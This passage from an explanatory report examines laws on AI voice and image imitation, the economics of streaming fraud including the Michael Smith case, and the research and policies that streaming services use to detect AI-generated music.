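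To get an AI imitation removed, labels look for copyrighted material in the file, such as a sample. When YouTube removed "Heart on My Sleeve" in 2023, Universal Music's notice concerned a sample in the track, not the imitated voices. An imitator can avoid that problem by leaving the sample out. The US Copyright Office concluded in its 2024 report *Digital Replicas* that existing law gave too little protection against unauthorized replicas, and recommended a new federal right.

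### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. It requires platforms to remove both real photographs and "digital forgeries" made with AI, so neither the victim nor the platform has to determine whether an image is real. The Act doesn't help a singer whose voice is cloned or a celebrity whose face appears in a scam advertisement.

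The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban took effect when the president signed the Act in May 2025, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process. A valid removal request must include a signature, identify the image and its location, give contact details and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The duty covers most sites and apps that host users' posts, including those of nonprofits, but *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that broadband and email providers are exempt.

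Platforms must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies of a reported image, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The FTC also encourages them to share hashes, short codes computed from a file, with services such as StopNCII.org, so that other platforms can recognise the same image and the victim doesn't have to report it to each one.

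The penalties push platforms towards removal. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removing unless an image is clearly lawful. Suppose a wrong removal costs the platform $50, mostly in dealing with the uploader, and refusing a valid request costs the full $53,088. By the removal threshold worked out earlier, the platform should remove anything with more than about one chance in a thousand of being unlawful. If the FTC penalised only one in a hundred of these refusals, the threshold would rise only to about 9%.

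A low threshold is easier to defend here than for songs, because the harm to a victim is severe and grows as the image spreads. But it also harms some people, such as an adult performer whose rival or former partner reports her lawful videos. The Act gives her no right to file a counter-notification, so she depends on whatever appeal the platform offers.

The FTC began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026, then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. It objected that they appeared to give victims no way to request removal, so the letters don't show whether large platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report a platform that had not responded within 48 hours.

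Federal prosecutors have also used the Act, and Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that some of their cases raise serious questions. The criminal ban applies to people who publish images, so these prosecutions don't show how platforms handle removal requests.

### Tennessee's right in a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has protected voices, including simulated ones, since July 2024. Anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy is liable, and so are makers of tools whose main purpose is to produce such copies. A label with an exclusive contract can sue on its singer's behalf. An unsigned singer would have to hire her own lawyer, which makes little financial sense if the clone costs her $20 a month.

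It is uncertain whether a person imitated by AI could win a lawsuit against a platform. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state intellectual property laws as well as federal ones. The NO FAKES bill would avoid this problem by stating that it counts as an intellectual property law under Section 230.

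### The NO FAKES bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

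Under the bill, the person imitated or their label sends the platform a notice, and the platform must remove the copy as soon as that is technologically and practically feasible. A platform built around user uploads must also block later uploads that match the copy's digital fingerprint. The platform chooses the matching technique, which must be practically certain not to confuse two files. This could be a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. An imitator could then get past the block by converting the file to another format, and the person or label would have to send another notice.

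The bill applies this procedure to recordings that consumers upload themselves, so it appears to leave out most of what distributors deliver to Spotify or Apple Music. For those deliveries, the service would be liable only if it knew that a recording was an unauthorised clone or deliberately avoided knowing. Distributors would be liable on the same basis, unless they acted as soon as they could after finding out.

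A platform that had tried in good faith to follow the rules would owe $25,000 for each imitation it wrongly left up, or the victim's losses plus the profits from the imitation if that total were greater. A platform that had not would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000, a limit that an imitation would reach after 150 plays.

#### Answering a notice

Earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notification, but the requirements are much stricter for the uploader than for the complainant. A complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. The uploader also has to supply a name, address and telephone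 number, which the platform can pass to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity to get a video back.

Even then, the platform doesn't have to restore the content. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that it goes back up if nobody sues within 14 days, but the U.S. Senate text sets that waiting period only for a platform that "opts to" restore it. A platform that leaves the content down runs no risk under the bill.

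The bill is tougher on false notices than copyright law is. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A label that sent notices automatically without considering parody could therefore owe large penalties. False counter-notifications carry the same penalty, which will probably frighten a hobbyist more than a label with its own lawyers.

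The bill also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who has no public recognition or whose voice has no commercial value. This protects musicians whose generated singer happens to sound like a stranger, but someone who deliberately imitates an unknown singer could also falsely claim coincidence, an argument that wouldn't work for a clone of Drake.

#### Supporters and opponents

The bill's supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). The US record labels' trade body restated its support in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (RIAA, 2026), and *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act* (Patience, 2026) reports that broadcasters in all 50 states have urged Congress to pass the bill. Large technology firms may find the bill easy to support because it mostly requires work they already do. YouTube, which endorsed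 an earlier version in 2025, already matches fingerprints and handles removal requests on a huge scale.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* also lists as critics the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. NetChoice's Amy Bos calls the penalties a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. Cruz asked whether AI videos like those President Trump posts, or satire from The Onion, could break the law.

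The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary and news, so on paper most such videos would be lawful. But a platform that receives a notice applies those exemptions at its own risk. If it reasonably believes an item is not a digital replica, the bill limits damages to actual losses. The bill doesn't clearly do the same for a platform that accepts that a video is a replica but reasonably considers it satire. Extending the limit to such cases would answer much of Cruz's objection without weakening the bill against scams.

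### European rules

The DSA gives uploaders the most protection. A platform that removes an upload must explain why, accept free appeals for at least six months and not leave the decisions entirely to software. The uploader can then go to an outside dispute body. Its decisions aren't binding, but the platform generally pays the fees if the uploader wins. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules but still have to accept notices.

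The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor uploads. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, must assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. The law lists measures for doing this, including marking deepfakes that people could mistake for real. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

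The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to national law, so the same notice about a cloned voice may succeed in one member state and fail in another. The Danish government's 2025 draft amendment to the Copyright Act would give such notices a clear legal basis in Denmark. It would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire, and would protect them until 50 years after death. The draft set 31 March 2026 as its starting date, but readers should check what the Danish parliament has adopted.

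The AI Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, fall on the makers and users of generators, not on the platforms that host the results. Makers must mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, but a hobbyist who clones a singer's voice has no such duty. The European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026.

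### Who should do the searching?

A duty to act only after a complaint costs a platform little, because the person imitated has to do the searching. If searching takes an unsigned singer $1,100 worth of time a year, as estimated earlier, 10,000 singers would spend $11 million worth of time a year, and many would still miss most clones.

A duty to monitor moves this cost to the platform, which can check each upload once against every enrolled voice. That works for a short list of famous singers, but false matches increase with the length of the list. If the software wrongly matches two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons, a service with 10,000 enrolled singers would average one false match per upload. At Deezer, which receives roughly 180,000 uploads a day, that would mean about 180,000 false matches daily. Checking only uploads that an artifact detector had flagged would halve the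 number but still leave far too many to review. Voice matching on singing is much less accurate than this example assumes, so a law requiring platforms to find clones of everyone's voice would now force them either to ignore most matches or to remove a lot of legitimate music.

Monitoring also favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that software, enrolment, legal advice and an appeals team cost $3 million a year. A service with 200 million subscribers would pay 1.5 cents per subscriber, while one with 1 million would pay $3. The EU's 2019 copyright directive addresses this problem for copyright. It requires video-sharing platforms to make best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified, but sets lighter duties for services that are under three years old and have a turnover below €10 million. Imitators could move to these smaller services, but would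 find fewer listeners there.

A short deadline can also burden small firms. A forum that gets one request a month under the TAKE IT DOWN Act still needs someone available every weekend.

A duty to keep removed material from coming back falls between the two designs, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the NO FAKES bill both include a narrow form of it. If an imitator posts the same fake 20 times, the singer sends one notice instead of 20, and fingerprint matching can catch the rest. The duty would help more if lawmakers required platforms to use fingerprints that still match after compression and small edits, though this would cause some additional errors.

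In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the operator of an online marketplace that had carried a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that, under data protection law, such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. A marketplace can ask each advertiser for proof, but such checks would be much harder for a site that publishes millions of ordinary videos.

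The law could also require platforms to search for imitations of a person only after that person enrols, and only once the available software meets a set limit on false positives. The requirement could cover faces sooner than singing voices. It could also apply only to platforms above a certain size, which would exempt new services.

### How often legal notices are wrong

The best-known evidence comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the work in the complaint, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests in six months. Nearly 30% raised questions about their validity, including possible fair use. Most requests came from automated systems that searched for titles and names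 in search results. The study is old and focuses on search engines, so it is a poor guide to the error rate for voice clones today, but it shows how many mistakes an automated sender can make when checking a request costs more than sending it.

Some wrong notices are deliberate. In 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of sending fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to business competitors. A false claim about a voice could be harder for a platform to spot, because there is no registered work to compare with the upload.

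The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, outside bodies handling appeals under the DSA reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The 52% is not a general error rate because, like Content ID's dispute figures, it covers only decisions that people chose to contest. The disputes also involved all kinds of content, not just AI imitation. Their small number suggests that few people use the procedure.

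Cheaper appeals may change how both platforms and creators behave. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*, recreated the incentives of both groups in a laboratory. Under ordinary notice rules, participants playing platforms removed too much and those playing creators objected too little. Adding an outside dispute body, with fees that made platforms pay for their mistakes, reduced both problems. Real uploaders may behave differently, especially if they don't know they can appeal.

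Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has not yet produced comparable evidence. The FTC's website collects complaints about platforms that leave images up or offer no way to request removal, so its count won't include wrongful removals. The FTC's chairman has asked platforms to give every request an identifying number. If the agency also required them to publish how many requests they received and granted, and how many removals they later reversed, researchers could estimate over-removal before Congress extended similar duties to voices.

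## Why do imitators evade detection, and what makes it unprofitable?

Someone who uploads tracks to collect royalties will carry on as long as the tracks bring in more than they cost, counting the cost of getting caught. For streaming fraud, the expected profit per track is

(1 − *d*) × *s* × *r* − *c* − *d* × *f*

where *d* is the chance that a service catches the fraud before paying, *s* is the number of fake plays, *r* is the payout per play, *c* is the cost of the track and its plays, and *f* is the penalty.

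Suppose bots play a track 1,000 times at $0.003 a play, so it can earn $3, and the track and its plays cost $0.50. The uploader makes $2.50 if nobody notices. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even point:

*d* = (*s* × *r* − *c*) / (*s* × *r* + *f*)

With no penalty, the break-even detection rate is 2.50 / 3, or 83%, so services would have to catch more than five in six of these tracks for the uploader to lose money. A $1 penalty lowers the rate to 62.5%.

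| Cost of a track and its plays | Break-even with no penalty | With a $1 penalty | With a $10 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| $0.50 | 83% | 62.5% | 19% |
| $0.10 | 97% | 72.5% | 22% |

Cheaper generation raises the break-even point. With no penalty, the break-even point approaches 100% as the cost approaches zero, so only near-perfect detection could make the scheme lose money. However cheap the track, a penalty of $1 keeps the break-even point at or below 75%, and one of $10 keeps it at or below 23%. Apple's charge of 10 to 50% of the fake plays' royalties would come to between $0.30 and $1.50 in this example, which would put the break-even point between 76% and 56%, provided the distributor can collect the charge from the fraudster.

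An upload fee is harder to avoid than a penalty because the uploader pays it whether or not anyone catches the fraud. A $1 fee per track would raise the cost in the example to $1.50 and lower the break-even point to 50%. Distributors that sell unlimited uploads for a flat yearly price charge nothing for each extra track. A musician who releases ten songs a year would pay $10 a year, while someone who uploads 10,000 tracks a month would pay $10,000 a month. A distributor could refund the fee once a track had attracted some genuine listeners, but musicians whose songs nobody plays would still lose it.

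### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician charged in 2024, left unusually detailed records of what streaming fraud costs and earns. Prosecutors quoted many of his emails in the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024).

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of his operation. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts on the streaming services, or 1,040 in all. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. He estimated that each play earned half a cent, which would bring in $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

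At that rate a bot started a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night, and earned about $95 a month. Smith usually signed his bots up to family plans. If a family plan for six people cost $15 a month, each bot cost $2.50 and earned 38 times as much. This gap exists because the pro rata system pays by the number of plays, regardless of how much the account contributes to the pool.

#### Why he needed so many songs

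Smith had too few songs to spread the plays across. He used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough. In December 2018 he told two partners that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies.

By then Smith had begun working with the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. Smith gave the songs and artists randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calm Baseball" for an artist. The examples in the indictment don't impersonate known performers, so searching for cloned voices or checking artists' profiles would have done little to detect them.

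Smith's plays grew quickly. He reported 88 million plays in total by June 2019 and income of about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023, his bots played artificial tracks 80.9 million times, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about $0.003 a play.

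A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs gives each song 20,000 plays, which over several years and several services looks like the following of a minor act. Prosecutors were therefore right that spreading plays over many songs helps them evade detection, though they wrongly wrote that a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs would leave each song with only a couple.

#### What it cost him

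Between about 2020 and 2023, Smith put $1.3 million of his royalties onto debit cards, which he used to pay for bot accounts. Divided by 4 billion plays, that is about 33 cents per thousand. The true cost was somewhat higher, because the plays cover a longer period than the payments and the figure leaves out computers and the people he paid to register accounts.

Smith also said in 2019 that the AI company's chief executive and a music promoter each received 10% of the proceeds. If that continued, they together took 60 cents of every $3, but only when a service paid, so they carried part of the risk. On these figures, services would have had to withhold about 86% of his royalties before he lost money on the plays.

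#### Warnings he survived

Music companies suspected Smith long before prosecutors charged him. In March 2018 a distributor questioned one of his songs, and that October it told him it would remove all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service reported him to another distributor. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from streaming services in the United States, stopped paying him. He lost money and outlets each time, but he kept what he had already received and could continue elsewhere.

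In his replies, Smith demanded proof, complained that the service had given him "no chance to defend myself" and said he had hired promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. Honest artists with unexplained bot plays make the same complaints, so a service learns very little from a denial and more from evidence. Smith's representatives assured the Mechanical Licensing Collective in 2023 that he had written the songs himself. An artifact detector might have helped to test that claim, though it could not have shown who ran the bots.

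#### The sentence and its effect on others

Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*). That is less than the $10 million prosecutors originally alleged and the $12 million he boasted of, and the published documents don't explain the difference.

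On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced a North Carolina man to 18 months in prison for streaming fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls this the first US conviction for streaming fraud and notes that Denmark had prosecuted a case earlier.

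Smith's scheme took $8 million of other people's money over seven years, but his lawyers had a point when they argued that it hardly affected any individual artist. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, puts the industry's streaming revenue in 2024 at more than $20 billion. Smith's average yearly take was about 0.006% of that, so a musician with $10,000 of royalties lost roughly 60 cents a year. These small losses help explain why no musician raised the alarm.

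His lawyers also said that the publicity would deter others. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people commit this fraud partly because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". That perception is probably accurate. If prosecutors catch one fraudster in a hundred and courts only take back what the fraudster earned, the expected penalty is one cent per stolen dollar. To make fraud unprofitable at that rate, the penalty on conviction would have to be 100 times the gain. Prison adds to the penalty, but a handful of prosecutions can deter only people who greatly overestimate their chance of being prosecuted.

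### How cheap tracks hide fake plays

The basic formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but Smith's emails show that it rises with the number of plays per track. Suppose, for illustration, that a service catches 10% of tracks with 1,000 fake plays, 20% of those with 2,000, and so on up to 100% of those with 10,000. A fraudster can run a million plays a month at $0.0003 each and chooses how many tracks to spread them over. Fewer tracks cost less, but the service catches a larger share of them.

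| Cost of one track | Most profitable number of plays per track | Chance that the service catches a track | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 4,080 | 41% | $250 |
| $2.00 | 2,580 | 26% | $1,150 |
| $0.20 | 820 | 8% | $2,210 |
| $0.01 | 180 | 2% | $2,590 |

When the price of a track falls from $2 to one cent, the fraudster's profit more than doubles, and the share of tracks the service catches drops from 26% to 2% with the same detection software. At $20 a track, roughly what a very cheap human recording might cost, the fraudster cannot make a profit. Generators therefore help fraudsters both by lowering the cost of songs and by making it affordable to spread streams thinly across many tracks.

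Checks on single tracks are much less effective against this approach. A service does better to add up plays across all of an uploader's tracks, or to look at the accounts playing them. Each of Smith's songs had a modest number of plays, but his accounts each streamed 636 songs a day, which few people do.

Requiring a minimum number of plays also makes it less profitable to spread plays thinly across many tracks. Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. In the example, a monthly minimum of 1,000 plays would cut the profit from one-cent tracks by only 8%, to about $2,390. A monthly minimum of 5,000 would cut it by more than half, but it would also withhold up to $15 in royalties on each legitimate song that fell short.

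### Getting past the detectors

Imitators and fraudsters evade detection mainly by altering the audio, switching to a generator that the detector wasn't trained on, mixing human and generated material, and opening new accounts or moving to other distributors. Smith, for instance, used at least three distributors.

How much income an uploader loses by evading detection depends on the purpose of the upload. Bots will play anything, so a fraudster can distort a track heavily without losing income. Smith's supplier reminded him that the songs were not music but "instant music". A cloned singer has to remain recognisable, and fans will notice if the voice is much too fast or too high, so heavy alteration suits streaming fraud better than imitation. Mixing suits imitation well, because a cloned voice over a human band still sounds like the singer and often gets past an artifact detector.

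Altered audio is also poor evidence of evasion, and a platform that treated every sped-up track as an attempt to evade detection would mostly accuse fans. Dugelay and colleagues point out that speeding songs up is a normal creative technique in nightcore, a genre of fast, high-pitched remixes, and a common way to fit music to TikTok videos.

The better solution is a detector that still works after the change. In MUSEBENCH, modest changes in pitch or tempo made the published Deezer method miss more than 90% of AI tracks. In July 2026, Dugelay and colleagues presented a detector that measures frequency on a logarithmic scale. It largely solves the problem for changes of speed. They tested it on songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. On altered songs from Suno version 5, it reached an F1 score of 0.986, against 0.675 for the older method, even though both were trained on altered audio.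 On Udio songs it reached 0.855.

A detector with an F1 score of 0.986 can still make many mistakes. Dugelay and colleagues report a precision of 0.989 for the same test, which used equal numbers of AI and human tracks. The detector must therefore have caught about 98% of the AI songs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human ones. At that rate, a service that received 90,000 human tracks a day would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 of them, compared with fewer than 9 at the rate Deezer gives for its own tool. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but the detector would miss more AI songs.

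The new detector still caught only about 16% of Suno version 5 songs whose pitch had been shifted without changing their speed (F1 score 0.279, precision 0.987). Its AUC was 0.963, so it ranked most AI songs above most human ones, but most of the AI songs scored below the threshold. A lower threshold for pitch-shifted audio could catch many of them. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation, which changes the balance of high and low frequencies, or compression of the file or its loudness, so an evader could still try these edits.

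### Keeping a detector current

Dugelay and colleagues trained their detector on songs from three generators, and they say it has to be retrained to recognise others. Training takes less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card once the software has extracted the spectral peaks. Obtaining enough songs from a new generator is harder, since the team used 5,000 from each.

Du, Li and He (2026), in *IncrementDET*, try to reduce that burden. They count at least twelve text-to-music generators released between 2023 and 2025, or about one every three months. Ordinary detectors adapt badly to this pace because training a neural network only on the newest generator makes it forget the older ones, and retraining on everything takes time and requires the service to keep all the old samples.

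IncrementDET avoids this by never changing what it has already learned. A large music model, trained earlier for general purposes, turns five seconds of each track into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each generator, the system learns one set of weights, called a needle, that separates that generator's lists from those of human recordings. It flags a track if any needle gives it a high enough score, and names the generator whose needle responds most strongly.

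To add a new generator, the system trains one more needle and leaves the others unchanged. With 25 sample tracks and thresholds meant to flag 5% of human music, it detected 93.2% of the new generator's output and 99.2% of the output of the other eleven. SpecTTTra, a neural network updated with the same 25 tracks, detected 84.6% of the new output but only 43.1% of the old. In the main experiment, with 300 samples per generator, one update took 9 to 14 seconds, compared with 14 to 26 minutes for full retraining.

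#### Why false alarms add up

Every needle is another chance to accuse a human musician. If each of twelve needles wrongly flagged 5% of human tracks, independently of the others, together they would flag 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The needles' mistakes overlap somewhat, so the measured rate was 33.6% on familiar sources of music and 41.0% on new ones. To keep the total at a target *α*, Du and colleagues allow each of *n* needles a rate of only

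1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*n*)

For twelve needles and a 5% target, this is about 0.43% per needle. With the correction, the total was 3.2% to 4.3% on familiar sources and 5.5% to 7.9% on new ones. The correction made every needle stricter, which reduced detection only slightly for most generators but lowered it from 99.5% to 82.5% for Suno.

The system is weak at detecting Suno's tracks, which matters because Suno seems to make most of the AI music that reaches streaming services. It caught 25.5% of Suno's tracks before it had any samples and 57% with only 25 samples. The system's average detection rate is higher partly because it gives a little-used research model the same weight as Suno.

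A 5% false-positive target is also far too high for a music service, which would wrongly flag 4,500 of 90,000 human tracks a day. To match the 0.01% that Deezer gives, each of twelve needles could wrongly flag only about one human track in 120,000. Du and colleagues set their thresholds using 2,000 human tracks, so a service would need a calibration collection many times larger. A large service has enough recordings, but it would have to make sure that none were AI-generated.

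They also checked whether the needles had learned to recognise music collections instead of generators, a likely cause of the errors on older human music in MUSEBENCH. They trained needles to pick out each collection of human music as if it were a generator. Most of these needles did badly, which is reassuring, but one separated its collection almost perfectly because the files were low-quality MP3s. The calibration collection should therefore include the same kinds of files that the service receives.

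The tests used only instrumental music, so they provide no evidence about cloned singers. Du and colleagues suggest splitting each song into vocals and accompaniment and training needles on each. Even then, a needle would identify the software that generated a voice, not the person whose voice it copied.

#### What has to be paid for again

The computing cost of all this could be small. At the low list price used earlier, rescanning Deezer's whole catalogue for each of four new generators a year would cost about $1.7 million. IncrementDET's design could avoid most of that expense because the large music model never changes. A service could store the 2,048 numbers for every track and run each new needle over them without opening the audio again. The numbers for 120 million songs would take up about a terabyte. At the speed Du and colleagues report, one consumer graphics card could compute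 them in about ten days, not counting the time to load and prepare the files.

Most of the recurring cost would be staff time. Someone has to notice a new generator, collect its output, choose a threshold, check for new kinds of mistakes and answer the musicians who complain. Deezer says it can add detection for almost any similar generator if it has examples. Evaders have less work, since switching generators may take only a new subscription.

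IncrementDET caught an average of 57% of a new generator's tracks before it had any samples from that generator, so an imitator who switches early has a good chance of getting through. This matters less if the service pays late. For example, a service that pays royalties two months after the plays and adds new generators to its detector within one month can check the tracks again before paying. Holding back the first payments to new accounts for longer gives the same protection, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

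### Which measures cut the payoff

Services often announce one policy to reduce AI music, fake plays and imitations. Different policies affect different terms in the profit formula, and some have almost no effect on the behaviour that prompted them.

Deezer's demotion of AI tracks means fewer people come across them, but it does little against bots, which play whatever their operator chooses. Deezer deals with bots by excluding plays it identifies as fake from royalties, which removes the income and works equally well on human recordings. The deletions it announced in July 2026 add little, because a deleted fraudulent track can be replaced for a few cents, and the rule against tracks unplayed for six months doesn't affect any track that bots are playing.

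Apple removes a song when its software classifies the song as made with an AI platform and most of the plays as manipulated. Requiring both findings protects musicians from false positives. If each test wrongly flags 1% of legitimate songs and the errors are independent, both tests will wrongly flag only one in 10,000. The rule doesn't remove AI music for being popular, and Apple describes removal as a last resort. But an AI song with 200 genuine plays would meet the threshold for removal after 201 fake ones, even if a stranger or rival bought them, and Apple's human reviewer may not be able to tell who did.

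Tidal has refused to pay royalties on fully AI-generated music and is about to ban it. Tracks caught by its detector therefore earn no royalties there, whether bots or people play them, but the policy treats Xania Monet's songs the same as Smith's. Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially with AI, and relies heavily on users to report it. Bots are less of a threat to Bandcamp because it mainly sells music instead of dividing a pool of royalties. A fraudster who bought his own album would get back less than he paid, since Bandcamp takes a commission.

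Spotify's spam filter detects upload patterns such as mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks, and Spotify stops recommending the tracks it flags. The filter works without determining whether AI made the music. Spotify's AI Persona badge marks acts that are themselves artificial, and Spotify leaves those acts out of recommendations too. Spotify can apply the badge only if it learns that an act is artificial, and a counterfeit Drake single is presented as the work of a real artist.

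| Measure | What the service has to detect | Effect on bot plays | Effect on a fake made for attention or malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer: no recommendations for AI tracks | AI | Almost none | Fewer people find it |
| Deezer and Apple: no royalties for fake plays | Fake plays | Removes the income | None |
| Deezer: deletes AI tracks used for fraud | AI and fake plays | Fraudster has to replace the track | None |
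| Deezer: deletes AI tracks unplayed for six months | AI, and a lack of plays | None | None |
| Apple: removes AI songs with mostly manipulated plays | AI and fake plays | Fraudster has to replace the track | None if real people play it |
| Tidal: no royalties for AI music | AI | Removes the income | None |
| Tidal and Bandcamp: ban on AI music | AI, or a user's report | Removes the track; bots earn little on Bandcamp anyway | Removes it, if the service notices |
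| Spotify: spam filter | Suspicious uploading | Little | None for a single ordinary upload |
| Spotify: AI Persona badge | An artificial act | Almost none | Little, if the fake uses a real artist's name |

#### Why one strict service changes little

Deezer recommends no AI tracks and pays nothing for the fake plays it finds, yet the number of AI tracks it receives each day grew about ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026. This growth doesn't mean that its policies failed, because uploaders pay their distributor nothing extra to include Deezer, so whether a track is worth making depends mostly on what the larger services pay.

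For the same reason, services could do much more by acting together. Suppose the $3 in the original example comes equally from four services, each with an independent 40% chance of catching the fraud. If they act separately, the uploader still collects $1.80 on average and makes a profit of $1.30. If one service's finding led the distributor to withhold royalties from all four, the uploader would collect only when all four missed the fraud, which happens 13% of the time. Average income would fall to $0.39, and the uploader would lose $0.11 per track, even though no detector had improved.

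False accusations would spread in the same way. If each service wrongly accuses 1% of honest musicians, the share who lose income everywhere would rise to nearly 4%. A distributor that acts on shared reports should therefore hold the money and ask for evidence before it confiscates anything or closes an account. The information sharing that IFPI's initiative calls for would need the same safeguard.

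#### Paying by subscriber

Streaming services could make many bots unprofitable without detecting them by paying each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, an approach Apple rejected. Each of Smith's bots could have earned back at most its own $2.50 monthly fee, minus the service's share, so he would have lost money on every account. Fraudsters could still use stolen accounts, where someone else pays the fee.

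Limiting the number of plays per account that count towards royalties would be a smaller change. At $0.003 a play, a limit of 1,000 plays a month would cap each bot's income at $3, barely above the cost of its subscription. Someone who listens to three-minute songs for three hours a day plays about 1,800 a month, so the limit would also reduce royalties for artists with devoted fans.

### Imitations with real listeners

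A clone that people choose to play is much harder to make unprofitable. Suppose a clone of a famous singer costs $1 to make and attracts 100,000 genuine plays, worth $300. With no penalty, the uploader expects to make money unless the chance of getting caught before payment reaches the break-even point of about 99.7%. If the service kept the clone out of recommendations and it lost nine tenths of its audience, the break-even point would still be 96.7%. A penalty equal to the royalties would lower the break-even point to about 50%, but someone would have to collect the penalty from the uploader.

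Checks for fake plays can't help when real people are listening to a cloned voice. Refusing royalties to AI music helps only if the detector recognises the track as AI, which it often won't if a human band plays behind the cloned voice. Requiring the singer's approval before release, or searching uploads for her voice, directly addresses the use of her voice without permission. Either way, the service can withhold the money while she decides, and the uploader can't avoid this by switching generators.

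Some imitators don't want royalties. Whoever posted the fake Eminem song in September 2026 may have wanted only an audience, which arrives before any payment is due. Withholding money achieves nothing in such cases, and the platform can limit the harm only by limiting how many people see the fake. Suppose a fake gets 10,000 views on its first day and the number halves each day after that, for a total of about 20,000. Removing it after one day prevents half the views, after two days a quarter, and after a week less than 1%.

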